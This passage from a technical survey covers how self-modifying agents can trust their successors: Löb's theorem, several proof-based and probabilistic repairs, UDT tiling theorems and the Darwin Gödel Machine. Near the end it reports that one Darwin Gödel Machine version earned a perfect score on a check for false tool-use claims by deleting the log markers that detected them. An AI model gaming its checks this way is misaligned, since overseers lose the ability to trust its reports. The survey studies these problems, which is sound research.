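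The agent also can't fully trust other machines. If an outside prover that uses P reports a result A that doesn't mention κ, the agent can conclude only that if κ is greater than 0, then A is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed only that this repair meets the first two of their four requirements.

### Fallenstein's ascending sequence

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a different way to keep an infinite series of theories, by asking each one to trust less. Fallenstein defines

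F_n = Peano Arithmetic + (ψ(n) → F_{n+1} is consistent)

where ψ(n) now refers to ZFC. As in the infinite descent, Peano Arithmetic can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so each F_n proves that F_{n+1} is consistent. It doesn't prove that everything F_{n+1} proves is true.

The labels in this ascending sequence increase from parent to successor, but the theories get slightly weaker. F_n proves everything F_{n+1} does and a little more. Logicians measure a theory's strength with a kind of infinite number called its proof-theoretic ordinal, and Fallenstein shows that this ordinal stops falling after finitely many generations.

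The proof that these theories are consistent uses a neat argument in two stages. The first takes place inside ZFC:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that encodes a contradiction in it.
2. Since ψ(n) is false, the extra axiom of F_n makes no claim, and F_n is just Peano Arithmetic.
3. F_{n−1} is then equivalent to Peano Arithmetic plus the statement that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. F_{n−2} adds the consistency of that theory, and so on up to F₀.
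4. ZFC can prove that every theory in this finite tower is consistent. So if ZFC is inconsistent, F₀ is consistent.

Suppose F₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this and, by step 4, could then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem a consistent theory can't do. So if ZFC is consistent, F₀ is too. If a later theory in the series were inconsistent, the theory before it would prove that the later theory is both consistent and inconsistent. That would make the earlier theory inconsistent as well, and so on back to F₀. Since all the theories are consistent, the extra axiom of each F_n is true, and the theories are sound.

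Fallenstein argues that consistency is enough for the goal of keeping trains apart. The same argument applies to every statement of the form "for all l, P(l) holds", where a computer can check P(l) for any given l. For the trains, P(l) is the property that no two trains share a section up to time l. An agent that uses F_n can therefore trust a successor that uses F_{n+1} with any such goal, and the sequence of successors can continue indefinitely.

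Fallenstein and Soares extend this to an agent that compares utilities, as long as the utilities are discounted. Let γ_t be the weight of step t, u_t the utility of a proposed action at that step and v_t the utility of the default action. The claim that the proposal is at least as good is equivalent to

γ₀u₀ + … + γ_m u_m + (all weights after step m) ≥ γ₀v₀ + … + γ_k v_k, for all m and k

The left side uses the highest possible utility, 1, for every step after m, and the right side uses 0 for the default action after step k. Both assumptions favor the proposal, so if it still scores lower, it is worse than the default action. Each comparison is a finite calculation if the weights, their total and the utilities are fractions that a program can compute.

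For example, suppose each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so the weights add up to 10. An action that earns 0.4 at every step has a total of 4, and a default that earns 0.5 has a total of 5. A false claim that the action is at least as good as the default would pass a check of the first 22 steps, because later steps could still make up the difference. After 23 steps, the action's total can be at most 4.53 and the default has already earned 4.56, so the check shows that the claim is false.

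The claim about the button, "someone presses it at some time", falls outside this form because it asserts that a suitable number exists. The agent can't trust its successor's proofs of such claims, so it can't use them to justify waiting, and it presses the button. But it also can't approve a successor because the successor will eventually finish some worthwhile task, unless there is a deadline or the task loses value with delay. Nor does the trust extend to the target theorem of a Gödel machine, that a proposal is strictly better, because "strictly better" means that at some point the proposal pulls ahead for good.

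There is a known limit on how far the sequence can be strengthened. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the result that no program can list an infinite series of sufficiently strong theories that are all *2-consistent* and each prove the next one 2-consistent. Roughly, a theory is 2-consistent if it doesn't conflict with any true statement of the form "for every k there is an l such that a checkable property holds". An agent needs a program to find its next theory, so it can't use such a series.

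### How the repairs compare

*Vingean reflection open problems* argues that parametric polymorphism and the "consistency waterfall", a modification of the infinite descent, each avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It therefore objects to how researchers usually present the subject, as a choice between the two. It adds that nobody has explained clearly enough what is still wrong with these repairs. The repairs fall short mostly on the last two of the four requirements.

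| | Descending chain | Infinite descent | Parametric polymorphism | Ascending sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust never falls below a base theory** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for "for all l" statements |
| **No gap between each case and all cases** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Approves its own program** | No, only with a weaker theory | Only with the next theory | Yes, but only for κ steps | Only with the next theory |
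| **Naturalistic trust** | Only in provers with weaker theories | Only in provers with later theories | Only if κ is greater than 0 | Only in provers with later theories, for "for all l" statements |
| **Approves harmless rewrites** | Yes, seven times from T₇ | Yes | Yes, for goals stated in κ steps | Yes, for "for all l" goals |
| **Presses the button** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

By Löb's theorem, an agent that uses a consistent theory from the table cannot fully trust an outside prover that uses the same theory. For example, an agent that uses F₅ can rely on a machine that uses F₆ but not on one that uses F₅, even though the machines are equally reliable.

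The ascending sequence is the best choice for the signalling program, whose goal is that something never happens. It allows unlimited rewrites, its theories are sound, and the program doesn't have to restate its goal in terms of an unknown number of steps. None of the four repairs is satisfactory for an agent that must eventually finish a task but has no deadline.

### Agents in causal graphs

A parent that trusts its successor's theory still has to show that its action will produce that successor. Soares (2014) studies this part of the problem in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*. A *causal graph* is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. The agent is a variable whose value is a program, and it can build a successor if one of its arrows leads to another variable whose value is a program.

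The parent in this model is a suggester-verifier. Soares shows that it can approve a successor of the same design if it can prove four things:

- The successor takes its default action unless it has a proof that another action is at least as good.
- The successor's default actions are worth at least as much as the parent's.
- Whatever the successor's theory proves is true.
- The parent's action really puts the successor's program in place.

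Soares relaxes the fourth condition because hardware can fail and other agents may interfere. The parent can include the chance of a failed installation when it compares default actions. Suppose a failed installation is worth 0.2, the new default actions are worth 0.5 on average, and the parent's own default is worth 0.45. The parent can still approve the installation if the chance of failure is at most one in six.

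Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build other robots, provides an example. Soares turns it into a causal graph with variables for every square, every robot and every tick of a robot's processor. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove that its action will put a particular program on its own processor for the next time step, or on the processor of a new robot it can build.

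The third condition, however, is the trust that Löb's theorem forbids when parent and successor share a theory. Soares assumes this trust rather than deriving it, so his result doesn't overcome the obstacle. It does show that the rest of the argument works in a fairly rich environment once a designer has supplied the trust in some other way, such as with a descending chain.

### Reflection in the HOL theorem prover

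Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented part of the theory in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They distinguish *outer HOL*, the logic that HOL4 uses, from *inner HOL*, the same logic described as an object that one can reason about in outer HOL. MIRI explained in its announcement, *New paper* (2015), that researchers who study only the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie.

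Their software proves statements of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". By an earlier theorem, whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every structure that satisfies its axioms. The software builds one such model and proves that φ means the same in that model as it does outside. Building the model requires assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, and inner HOL can't make the same assumption. If inner HOL assumes one such cardinal, outer HOL has to assume two, so the descending chain recurs.

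To get past this obstacle, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented *model polymorphism*, which uses an unspecified number t much as parametric polymorphism uses κ. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every version has to keep the same replacement mechanism, the designers can verify the mechanism once, without any need for repeated trust. Updates that change the mechanism itself are harder to handle.

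In that case, the system installs a version v only if it has a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested inaccessible cardinals implies that v and its successors are safe for t updates. The following table shows this for three updates.

| Version | Nested cardinals assumed | Updates for which it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 3 | 3 |
| First replacement | 2 | 2 |
| Second replacement | 1 | 1 |
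| Third replacement | 0 | 0 |

Each replacement has one fewer cardinal to rely on, which is enough because it also has one fewer update to account for. Since the proof covers every t at once, the system can apply the same requirement in every generation without counting down. However, concluding that the system is safe forever requires assuming t nested cardinals for every t. A larger infinite size called a Mahlo cardinal would provide them. Set theorists do use that assumption, but it is much stronger than the one for a single step.

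MIRI reports that the most important unexpected difficulty came from polymorphism, a feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to infinitely many types of object. The software has to build its model separately for each type that a statement uses. The code that automates the process is about 1,800 lines, and about 1,000 lines of proof support it.

The work addresses the Löbian obstacle using the same approach as parametric polymorphism. It produced the reasoning that a self-replacing system would need, but not the system itself. The plan was to build simple agents next. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, reports from an interview with Kumar that his team had tried to apply model polymorphism to agents in Botworld. Kumar said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking. The team built much of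 the infrastructure and came to understand better what a prototype would require.

### Systems that avoid the obstacle

Some theorem provers already let users change the rules of proof. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an extension of the prover Nuprl with a rule that infers φ from a proof that φ is provable. Each use of the rule has a level, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels, which makes this a practical version of a descending chain. Another prover, Milawa, lets a user replace its proof checker, given a proof that the new checker can't prove anything the old one couldn't. This requirement avoids the obstacle because the proof only compares the two checkers and doesn't have to show that either proves only truths. But it also means that Milawa can become faster or more convenient but can't accept an axiom that would let it prove more, even if people have good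 reason to believe that axiom.

Other researchers have looked for logics in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold, such as Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics. The theorem follows from four conditions, so a logic that keeps full trust in its own conclusions has to give up at least one of them or become inconsistent. Giving one up may be reasonable if □ stands for belief, since a person can believe something without believing that she believes it. But if □ means "there is a proof in T" and T contains Peano Arithmetic, all four conditions are mathematical facts, so a designer can't drop any of them. These logics avoid the obstacle by describing a different kind of agent, and someone still has to explain how such an agent would check a successor's reasons.

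Amin's proposal, the most recent for self-changes that carry proofs, also works in a setting where the obstacle doesn't arise. Some programming languages of the 1980s let a program rewrite its own interpreter, but proving anything about the result was almost impossible, and language designers turned to more limited tools. Amin argues that the idea is worth another try because small, reliable proof checkers such as Lean have become practical and language models can now propose changes together with their proofs.

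Each change in Amin's system only has to preserve existing behaviour, and the Lean proof checker stays outside the system, so no level has to prove that its own theory is sound. An agent that could also replace the checker would need such a proof to rely on what the new checker accepts. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

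## Repairs that use probability or testing

Instead of demanding proof, an agent could take any action whose expected result is good enough, and approve a successor by the same standard. But expectations are less stable than proofs, because a single new fact can reverse them. If a theory proves that an action keeps the trains apart, the proof stays valid however many facts the agent learns later.

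Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 how this can go wrong. An action pays $50 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, and the agent accepts any action with an expected payoff of at least $20. If no one has seen the coin, the expected payoff is 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30, so the agent accepts the action. (Their paper prints $25, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) But suppose an untrusted suggester can see the coin and proposes the action only on tails. The verifier can't see the coin, so it calculates $30 and accepts every proposal, and the agent gets $10 each time.

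A suggester that has to send proofs can't play this trick. If the theory is sound, there is no proof on tails that the action pays at least $20, and a proof that it pays at least $10 is equally good whoever sends it. With expectations, the fact that the suggester made the proposal is itself evidence. If it proposes the action with probability h on heads and t on tails, a proposed action is worth

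(50h + 10t) / (h + t)

which reaches $20 only if h is at least a third of t. So the agent has to know how the suggester picks its proposals, and the suggester-verifier design was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Hiding the coin doesn't always help. Suppose "heads" means that the trillionth digit of π is even. A verifier with little computing time can reasonably give this a probability of one half, while a suggester with more time can compute the digit. Any successor worth building has the same advantage over its parent. The advantage is useful if the successor shares the parent's goal. If the default action pays $20, a successor that acts only on heads is worth $35 on average, while one that acts only on tails is worth $15.

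### A system that knows its own probabilities

Probability may still help with the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But he didn't show that probabilistic agents can approve their successors.

In the same year, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a system that gives a probability to every sentence in its language, including sentences about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a theory can't define its own truth. Write P(φ) for the probability of φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) for the term that stands for this number inside the system's language. The system obeys a *reflection principle*. For all fractions a and b,

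if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

So if φ has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the system is certain that it does.

We can test this with a sentence L that is true exactly when P assigns it a probability below 30% (L ↔ P(⌜L⌝) < 0.3).

- If P(L) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that it was below 0.3. That would make it certain of L, so P(L) would be 1.
- If P(L) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that and so certain that L is false, and P(L) would be 0.
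- So P(L) is exactly 0.3.

The principle leads to no contradiction here because it never makes the system certain of the exact value. The system is certain that P(⌜L⌝) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and in every narrower interval around 0.3, but it assigns a probability of 30 per cent to the value being slightly below 0.3. The premise needs "<" rather than "≤", which appears in a version quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. With "≤", a and b could both be 0.3, and the system would have to be certain that a number lies strictly between 0.3 and 0.3.

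The system has several drawbacks as a repair. The proof that it exists uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute the probabilities. The system also requires that, in the cases where L is true, P(⌜L⌝) is below 0.3 by less than 1/10, 1/100 and every other ordinary fraction, which is impossible for an ordinary number. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent system with this property puts all its probability on nonstandard models. The system therefore has the same flaw as the infinite series of theories in the theorem that Yudkowsky (2013) reports.

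A parent needs to reason about the reflection principle as well as obey it. For example, it should be able to state in its own language that its successor's probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the system can be certain of its own coherence, but must assign probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and also satisfies an internal version of the principle. This resembles Gödel's result about consistency, and it suggests that the limit remains in a different form when probabilities replace proofs.

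The system also fails the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for a later agent to press. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives the argument for agents with reflective oracles, which researchers derived from Christiano's system. Agent i must press unless it is certain that a later agent will. Let bᵢ be the probability that agent i or a later one presses:

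1. Suppose bᵢ is less than 1.
2. The chance that someone after agent i presses can't be higher, so it is less than 1 too.
3. Agent i therefore has to press, which makes bᵢ equal to 1 and contradicts step 1.
4. So bᵢ is 1 for every agent.

Every agent is certain that the button will get pressed, but nothing forces any particular agent to press it. An oracle can consistently predict that each agent waits. According to the post, the proof for Christiano's system is similar but not identical. The post also mentions Fallenstein's suggestion, similar to discounting, to allow only utility functions on which very late actions have very little effect.

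### Logical induction and trust in later beliefs

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed *logical induction* in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Unlike Christiano's system, it comes with an algorithm, although one far too slow to be practical. The algorithm runs a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ turns out to be true, and its price on day n is the probability Pₙ(φ). Each day the market receives a few more proven theorems. Prices must be set so that no trading strategy that an efficient program can carry out earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

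Two theorems about the market's later prices follow from this condition. Let m be a day after n, and let Eₙ be the market's expectation on day n. According to the first,

Pₙ(φ) ≈ Eₙ[P_m(φ)]

so today's probability is close to the probability that the market expects to have later. If it expected to be more confident next week, it should already be more confident now. To see why, suppose that shares in one sentence after another cost 60 cents today and predictably cost over 90 cents a week later. A trader could buy each share and sell it a week later for a profit of more than 30 cents, and could repeat this forever.

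The second theorem is about trust. Let I be a soft test of whether the later price is above p: it is 0 at p or below, and rises to 1 over a small interval above p. Then

Eₙ[φ × I] ≳ p × Eₙ[I]

where φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. In words, if the market learned today that its later price for φ will be clearly above 0.9, it would give φ a probability of at least about 0.9 today.

A logical inductor's trust in its own later prices is a weaker analogue of the soundness schema. The inductor can trust its later price for φ when it cannot yet tell whether φ is true, whereas a proof-based parent can trust its successor's proof of φ only if it can already prove φ itself.

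The test has to be soft because of sentences like L. Suppose φ is "the market's price for this sentence on day m will be below 0.3". Given that this price will be above 0.3, φ is false, so its conditional probability should be 0, not 0.3. A sharp test at 0.3 would therefore make the theorem false. With a soft test, the price settles so close to 0.3 that the value of I stays near 0, and the inequality still holds.

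The main weakness is that nobody can say in advance how fast the error allowed by ≈ and ≳ shrinks towards zero as n grows. Demski and colleagues point out that the market's early beliefs "can be almost anything". It can be certain of something false, as long as it doesn't keep making a mistake that an efficient program could find. The theorems are also about beliefs, whereas a parent has to decide what to do. The later prices come from the same market, so the theorems don't cover a separate machine running its own market.

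### Tiling theorems for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues study decisions directly. They ask whether an agent that uses updateless decision theory ever strictly prefers to modify itself, and they call their answers "mathematical sketches". Their agents use Dai's two versions of the theory, now called UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. UDT 1.0 finds the best response to one observation at a time, and UDT 1.1 chooses the responses to all observations at once. In the formulas below, π\* is again the agent's own name for its policy.

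Suppose the signalling program can install a patch m during a quiet moment (observation o), and the patch makes it always answer "green" to an approaching express train (observation o′). For each such action, Demski and colleagues assume a matching action m̂ that looks the same from outside but doesn't change the program. Their example is a robot that only pretends to rewire itself with a soldering iron. For any policy π, the *effective policy* eff(π) produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. If π installs the patch, eff(π) takes m̂ instead and still answers "green" to express trains.

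The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, *Policy Fairness*:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π\* = π₁) = E(u | π\* = π₂)

In other words, only outward behaviour matters. The proof takes three lines:

1. Take any policy π that modifies the agent.
2. Since eff(π) contains no modifications, eff(eff(π)) = eff(π), so π and eff(π) have the same effective policy.
3. By Policy Fairness they are worth the same, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers π.

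Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this approach because of the Vingean principle. The approach settles every answer in a single calculation, so an earlier self never has to trust a later one, even if the agent repeats the calculation before each action.

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses each answer while still uncertain about the others. But this uncertainty can give it a reason to modify itself. In the earlier button example, where two greens earn $10 and two reds earn $5, an agent that is 90 per cent sure its other choice will be red values red at $4.50 and green at $1. An action that presses green and also fixes the other answer as green would be worth $10, so the agent would strictly prefer it.

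The paper's first theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assumption. Let π₀ be the full list of answers that the agent will actually give. *Policy Coordination* is the condition that, for every policy π and every observation o,

if E(u | π\* = π) ≥ E(u | π\* = π₀), then E(u | π\*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π\*(o) = π₀(o))

If a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's answers must also look at least as good as the agent's. The button example violates this condition because two green presses are better than two red presses, but a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

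Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly preferred the patch m after observation o. Policy Fairness implies that eff(π₀) is exactly as good as π₀, so Policy Coordination implies that eff(π₀)'s answer to o looks at least as good as m. But that answer isn't a self-modification, which contradicts the strict preference. The argument is valid, but Demski and colleagues call the assumption behind it "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

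### Faith in joint argmax

Their main theorem replaces this assumption with five narrower ones. Let N be the set of actions that don't modify the agent, and let w(a, c) be the expected utility if the agent answers o with a and o′ with c:

w(a, c) = E(u | π\*(o) = a ∧ π\*(o′) = c)

J and K are two descriptions of the agent's answer to o′. J is the answer in the best pair, argmax_c max_{a∈N} w(a, c). K is the answer that UDT 1.0 picks for o′ alone, argmax_c E(u | π\*(o′) = c). The agent can use both descriptions without knowing which action each one refers to.

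| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | The patch m fixes one answer, to a different observation, and that answer isn't another self-modification. | m sets π\*(o′) = c, with o′ ≠ o and c ∈ N |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Installing the patch is worth the same as pretending to install it and giving the fixed answer anyway. | E(u \| π\*(o) = m) = w(m̂, c) |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Relying on "whichever answer belongs to the best pair" is worth at least as much as the best pair. | max_{a∈N} E(u \| π\*(o) = a ∧ π\*(o′) = J) ≥ max_{a∈N, c} w(a, c) |
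| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that its separate choice for o′ matches the best pair. | P(K = J) = 1 |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0. | P(π\*(o′) = K) = 1 |

The paper states Faith in Joint Argmax for every set of actions, but the proof uses it only for N. It runs as follows:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the patch is worth w(m̂, c).
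2. This can't be more than the largest value of w over all pairs whose first action is in N, because m̂ is in N.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, this largest value is at most max_{a∈N} E(u | π\*(o) = a ∧ π\*(o′) = J).
4. By Action Coordination, J can be replaced with K.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will answer o′ with K, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is max_{a∈N} E(u | π\*(o) = a), the value of the best action that doesn't modify the agent.

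So the patch is never strictly better than the best ordinary action. Suppose the program can either wait or test its lamps in the quiet moment, and can later either hold the express or give it a green signal.

| | Hold the express | Green signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Test the lamps | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A patch that takes as much time as waiting is worth 0.7. Testing the lamps and leaving the later choice open is worth 0.8 if the program trusts itself to choose green. Even a patch that the program could install while testing the lamps would be worth only the same 0.8.

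Now suppose the program thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its later calculation will go wrong and hold the train. Testing the lamps is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, less than the patch's 0.8, so the program would rather settle the answer now than leave it to its later self. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this kind of doubt.

This result respects the Vingean principle better than the one for UDT 1.1, since the agent knows only that its later actions will follow the rule. But Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption comes close to violating the principle in another way. The agent has to know or overestimate how good its later action will be, though it doesn't have to know the action itself. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

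An appendix proves a variant in which an agent trusts a single argmax, even after learning one of its other answers. This variant has a stronger conclusion, that each modification is worth no more than pretending to make that same modification. But it requires the agent to be certain that learning one of its answers would never change the best choice for another. Demski and colleagues prefer the version in the main text.

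### Agents that can't calculate everything

These proofs put one expectation inside another, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano's system could do this but isn't computable. Demski and colleagues therefore want to rebuild the result on logical induction, but UDT relies on the agent's prior. A logical inductor's prior is close to arbitrary because its market hasn't run long enough to correct its prices.

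They want the agent to use what it learns whenever doing so is advantageous, and a variant of the counterfactual mugging shows when that is the case. Omega still asks for $10 if the coin lands heads and, if it lands tails, pays $100 to agents who would have paid the $10. But the coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some demonstration flips first.

- If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. Nine heads in nine flips put the probability at exactly 10/11, so a tenth head would tip the decision towards refusing.
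- If Omega averages over every sequence of flips the agent might have seen, the coin counts as fair on average, and the agent should pay whatever it saw.

The agent should therefore take the evidence into account exactly when Omega does. For an agent that learns by thinking, it isn't clear what counts as evidence. Sam Eisenstat treats each day's full list of market prices as an observation. The market gives real prices only to "small" sentences, and a sentence that describes the whole list is too large, so Eisenstat adds rules for the large ones. These rules are still too weak, because a market can satisfy them while giving probability one to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's. Any change in prices is then an event to which the market gave probability zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would lead to a tiling theorem, but they don't prove one.

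*Tiling Without Omniscience* takes a different route and asks what happens if Faith in Joint Argmax is only approximately true. If the agent's trust falls short by ε, the same chain of steps gives

E(u | π\*(o) = m) ≤ max_{a∈N} E(u | π\*(o) = a) + ε

The error passes through once and doesn't grow. In the example with the express train, ε is 0.03, which is exactly how much better the patch looked. The paper's next case is an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns how much each pair of answers is worth. Under the paper's assumptions, the average of the errors ε₁, ε₂, … tends to zero, and so does the average amount by which the agent prefers to modify itself.

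A small average error can still include large individual errors. Suppose the agent makes an error of 1, the largest possible, in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By round 1,000,000 it will have made 20 such errors, for an average of only 0.00002 per round, and it will never stop making them. This guarantee is too weak for an agent that can ruin itself in a single round. The paper shows that if there is a gap between the best pair and every other pair, the agent picks the best pair in almost all rounds, but that still allows these exceptions.

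The theorem also assumes that the agent's expectation about one answer doesn't depend on the other. Suppose action a is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the answer to o′, and b is worth 0.8 or 0.1. Action a is better in both cases. But if the agent expects the second case whenever it takes a and the first whenever it takes b, it values a at 0.2 and b at 0.8. *Tiling Without Omniscience* offers two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can settle for a set of situations in which its choice is best whatever the other answer is, but that set may exclude the best outcome overall. Or it can commit to trying every pair of answers infinitely often, but less and less frequently. This guarantees the optimum in the long run, but a signalling program would have to try the pairs that cause train collisions.

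### How the theorems fit the naturalistic principle

UDT chooses all actions by maximising expected utility, whether the action is installing a patch, testing a lamp or giving a green signal. It has no separate criterion for internal changes. In this respect the theorems improve on the split rule from 2013, which let an agent rewrite itself without showing that the trains would stay apart.

The model still refers to the self in another way, because someone has to mark the self-modifying actions in advance and list which answers each one changes. The decision rules don't use these marks, so a wrong label can't license a dangerous action as it could under the split rule. But the theorem doesn't cover a mislabelled action. If the signalling program moves part of its search to a second processor and its designers have labelled this as an ordinary purchase, the program could end up with different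 answers, with no theorem about whether it should prefer them. Demski and colleagues agree that a more realistic treatment would derive the list from the action's consequences. Their model also assumes that every self-modification works, although physical modifications can fail.

Fairness is the more serious restriction. It lets other agents respond to what the agent would do in any situation, as Omega does, but not to how the agent works out its answers. Demski and colleagues consider it unfair to punish an agent for being written in C++ instead of Python. They argue that some assumption like this is unavoidable because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying the same.

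But an embedded agent's inner workings have physical effects. A search routine that gives the same answers in half the time uses less electricity and may let the agent decide before the express arrives. Under Policy Fairness, two programs with the same outward behaviour are worth the same, so saving electricity has no value. If the faster routine changes what the program manages to do in time, that change has to appear in its policy, but the model doesn't represent how long a decision takes. The theorems therefore show that an agent has no reason to change its answers by force, but they don't cover the most common reason for rewriting software, which is to get the same answers with less time or electricity.

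The results in *Tiling Without Omniscience* are also limited to cases where the earlier and later selves use the same set of market prices. The proof does not apply if a successor runs its own market, even an identical one, and the paper leaves that case open. So an agent could trust itself after a small patch, but it would have no theorem to justify trusting a copy of itself on another computer.

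### Whether to give up on Löb

In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to join the project, Demski explained why he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, with less suspicious-looking solutions, and that maximising expected value is a better model of an agent. He would also rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, and that these persist, than require a proof of safety for every action. He still expects Löbian reasoning to matter when agents cooperate, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem with Payor's Lemma, a related result whose proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence.

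Proofs are still worth pursuing too. So far, the probabilistic theorems assume much of the trust that the proof-based agents couldn't derive. The assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, like the soundness schema, lets a parent rely on a choice it hasn't seen. This assumption is at least consistent in simple cases, whereas a theory that proves its own soundness schema is inconsistent. But nobody has shown that a realistic agent would satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax.

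The proof-based agent wanted to prove that its successor would keep the trains apart, whereas the UDT theorems show only that the agent, judging by its own expectations, doesn't strictly prefer to change. An agent with badly wrong expectations could meet every condition of the theorems and still run a train into the goods wagon in section 4. The coin example also shows that an expectation can mislead the agent because of how someone selected it, a problem that proofs don't have. A designer could reasonably require proofs for small, critical pieces of code and use expectations for the rest.

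In the same discussion, a reader proposed avoiding the problem by keeping a top level of the learning algorithm fixed while everything below it improves. Demski replied that if designers don't know what algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a test. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, and the software it edits includes its own code. It works in a loop:

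1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have the parent study its own failures on coding tasks and rewrite its code.
3. Test the new version on a coding benchmark.
4. If the new version can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20.0 per cent for the first version. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files and had learned to generate several solutions and choose between them.

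This roughly satisfies the Vingean principle, because nobody has to predict what a new version will do before running it. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because no version has to establish that another's proofs are sound. But the agent can't change its underlying language model, the procedure that maintains the archive and picks parents, or the benchmark and its scoring. So it doesn't judge all changes by one rule. Its designers decided which parts it could change, and they excluded the criterion of action.

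As with the coin, a search that keeps the best of many versions selects for luck as well as skill. Suppose 80 versions each have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and each takes a test of 200 independent tasks. Their scores will have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the best will typically be around 58 or 59 per cent. Retesting the winner on new tasks corrects this, as long as nobody also uses those tasks for selection.

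A version can also raise its score without getting better at the task. In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have run tools, and they used markers in its log to detect when it did. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. People found this by reading the code, which they could do because every change was recorded.

Even a fair test supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose a new version of the signalling program runs for 10,000 simulated days without a collision. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its collision rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 days, or about one every nine years. The test also covers only this version. If the program is allowed to rewrite itself, the next version needs its own 10,000-day test, in a simulator that neither version can edit.
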